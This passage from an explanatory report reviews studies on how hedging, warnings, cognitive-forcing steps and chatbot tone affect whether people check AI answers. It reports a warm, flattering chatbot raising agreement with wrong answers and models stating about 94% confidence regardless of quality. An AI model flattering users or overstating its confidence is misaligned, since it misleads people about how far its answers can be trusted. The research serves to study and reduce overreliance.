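A chatbot can also express doubt in words. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, summarized by Villavicencio and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers that began with "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. First-person wording may work better because it sounds like an admission from the speaker rather than a standard disclaimer.

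Hedging can also make readers doubt right answers. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, low-confidence signals, including hedging sentences, lowered the accuracy ratings of both right and wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and hedging all of them makes readers reject an extra 10% of each. Readers would avoid one error and reject nine right answers. If the chatbot could instead hedge eight of the wrong answers and only ten of the right ones, and readers rejected half of the hedged answers in each group, they would avoid four errors and reject five right answers.

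In real conversations, hedging is linked to slightly more questioning. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 489,283 replies that users sent to chatbots. When the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation, users asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Most features of an answer were linked about equally to both reactions, but uncertain wording was linked slightly more to asking for support. The study can't show that the wording caused the questions, since difficult topics could produce both. A user who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" is also relying on the same system that may have made the mistake.

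A hedge would be more useful if it explained the doubt, as the fact-checkers interviewed earlier wanted. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, built a system that does this. It first measures how evenly a model divides its probability between three verdicts on a claim (supported, refuted or neutral), using the formula

−Σ *p* log *p*

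With natural logarithms, probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give an uncertainty of 0.39, while 40%, 40% and 20% give 1.05, close to the maximum of 1.10. The system then finds phrases in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict, and has the model explain its uncertainty by referring to them.

People rated these explanations as more helpful than ones written without the selected phrases. But even the best version mentioned only 44% of the agreements and conflicts it was supposed to cover. Sun and colleagues tested whether the explanations mentioned the words that had actually changed the model's uncertainty, and the highest correlation was only about 0.1. A reader should therefore treat such an explanation as a lead to follow up. If it points to two conflicting trials, the reader can compare them even if they didn't cause the model's uncertainty.

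### Warnings on every answer

The simplest confidence signal is a general warning that the AI can make mistakes. It can remind readers to think about checking, but it can't show them which answers to check because it appears on right and wrong answers alike.

A reminder can still help. Bo and colleagues added a sentence beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" to some of the AI's advice. Of their three designs, only this one significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice on the reasoning questions. It didn't do so when people estimated the number of beans in a jar, probably because they had no good way to check the count, whereas they could reread a reasoning question and look for a flaw in the AI's argument.

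This success may not last. Each person saw only four pieces of advice, while someone who uses a chatbot every day may see the same warning thousands of times. Bo and colleagues point to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. If 95% of answers are right, a reader who checks because of the warning will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20. The warning's position and wording also never change, so the reader soon has no reason to look at it.

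Bo and colleagues suggest varying the reminders within the conversation or showing them only when errors are especially likely. They didn't test either idea. Varying the wording might keep people reading for longer, but it wouldn't make the reminders more informative.

### Making people think first

A stronger form of friction, called cognitive forcing, requires people to do something before they can continue. A system might ask people for their own answer before showing the AI's, make them wait, or show the AI's answer only on request. The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and planned pauses interrupt quick judgments.

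Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing with AI advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technique reduced overreliance significantly more than standard explanations did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

Two more recent experiments with language models had less clear results. Bo and colleagues tested a design that gave people the AI's reasoning but not its final answer, so they had to work out the answer themselves. This made them better at resisting bad advice on both tasks, but they took significantly longer, and on the task with the jars they were also less likely to use good advice.

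Everyone in that experiment, including the comparison group, had to answer before seeing the advice, but this didn't prevent overreliance. On the reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% afterwards. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it.

Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review five pieces of AI writing, such as a summary of a news article. The AI first showed a plan, and three of the five plans contained a deliberate mistake. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

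Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered them missed significantly fewer mistakes than people who considered changes to the plan. But neither group differed significantly from people who faced no friction, so the simple comparison doesn't show that either step was better than none.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked the questions about assumptions to less accurate reviews than no friction (odds ratio 0.45). It also found that people did better on the writing with planted mistakes, although the simple averages showed they did worse. These two reversals suggest that the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in this analysis, in which case the corrected result would favor the questions about assumptions. As published, the experiment is weak evidence for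 either view.

The same problem makes it hard to tell whom the steps help. The adjusted analysis linked open-minded thinking to less accurate reviews, a link that would also reverse if the coding were wrong. In a separate analysis, people more familiar with AI were less likely to change their first judgment of the writing.

People rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, but the group that did both didn't review the writing significantly better than the others. In separate interviews, one person complained that considering changes to the plan "interrupted my thought process". Overall workload ratings were similar in all four groups, so a short exercise doesn't have to make a long task feel much harder. Someone who wants a one-sentence answer would probably mind the exercise more.

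Friction can also be much milder than an exercise. He and Liu's collapsible list added an extra click, and its users spent the longest reading sources.

### Whether a friendly tone changes checking

Friction is meant to slow readers down, but a warm and enthusiastic chatbot might do the opposite by putting them at ease. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested this in *The Decision to Verify* with 199 people, who each answered six factual questions. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of its suggestions were wrong. For example, it named French Guiana, a French territory, as the country with the most forest per person.

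The chatbot was neutral in half of the conditions and warm in the other half, where it gave the same information with emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!" Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Tone had no significant effect on whether people checked answers, but the warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong one. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have had about a 67% chance with the warm one. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to make people more likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong, and it didn't significantly change how many questions they got right.

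Whether people checked an answer depended more on the person than on any other factor. Eighty-two people visited at least one non-AI page for every one of the six questions, while 63 never visited one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, and they checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. Only 1% of the visits to non-AI pages were to links the chatbot had provided, so counting clicks on its citations would have missed nearly all of this checking.

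These figures probably overstate how much people check in everyday life. Yazan and colleagues asked participants to install the extension, encouraged them to use a search button and paid them for correct answers. People willing to install tracking software may also be unusual.

Friction that applies to everyone wastes the time of people who always check answers. It may also annoy people who never check, without changing their minds. A better system would interrupt people only when a check is likely to be worthwhile.

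### When slowing the reader down is worth it

Companies can object that friction may drive users to a faster product. The experiments described here can't show how many would leave, because no participant had a rival chatbot to switch to. But the objection is plausible, since people use chatbots largely for convenience. A company also can't protect users from errors once they have left. Most people who began the survey by Yazan and colleagues quit when asked to install the extension, though that is a much bigger request than a short pause.

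The objection is much weaker when friction appears only occasionally. In this invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and each added step takes the reader 30 seconds. The third row assumes the system can estimate which answers are most likely to be wrong, and the last row applies the same method to the 200 answers with the most at stake.

| Where the step appears | Answers with the step | Wrong answers among them | Readers' time |
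|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 1,000 | 50 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Answers chosen at random | 100 | 5 | 50 minutes |
| Answers most likely to be wrong | 100 | 30 | 50 minutes |
| Doubtful answers with high stakes | 20 | 6 | 10 minutes |

The method in the third row covers 60% of the wrong answers in a tenth of the time. But seven in ten interruptions are for right answers, so readers may still learn to click through them. Twenty of the 900 answers without a step are also wrong, and readers may trust these more because there was no interruption.

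To choose well, the system needs calibrated error estimates, meaning that about one in ten of the answers it gives a 10% chance of error are wrong. It also has to distinguish answers that are more likely to be wrong from those that are less likely. If 5% of all answers are wrong, a system that gives each one a 5% chance of error is perfectly calibrated but chooses no better than chance.

Asking the model how sure it is may not be enough. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Newer models may do better, but a company would have to test this for each kind of question.

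Readers' own doubts aren't a reliable trigger either. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were better at avoiding its wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones.

The system also has to estimate the stakes. Under the cost-benefit rule described earlier, a 2% chance of losing $5,000 justifies an interruption far more than a 40% chance of losing $10 worth of lettuces. A system that based interruptions only on uncertainty would therefore interrupt the wrong reader.

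A question's topic gives a rough idea of the stakes. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% of respondents considered it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice, compared with 77% for legal matters and 59% for everyday information. But someone asking about a drug dose could be a patient about to take it or a novelist checking a detail. The system could ask what the answer is for, but asking adds friction, so it should ask only when the topic is one where a mistake could do serious harm.

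Some triggers don't depend on the model's estimate of its own confidence. The system can record that it opened none of the pages it cites, that its sources disagree, or that a citation checker found no support for a claim. These triggers also give the reader something specific to look at, which a delay alone doesn't. If the system hasn't opened the pages it cites, as in the PayPal example, it should first open them and look for a more recent page, then interrupt the reader only if doubt remains.
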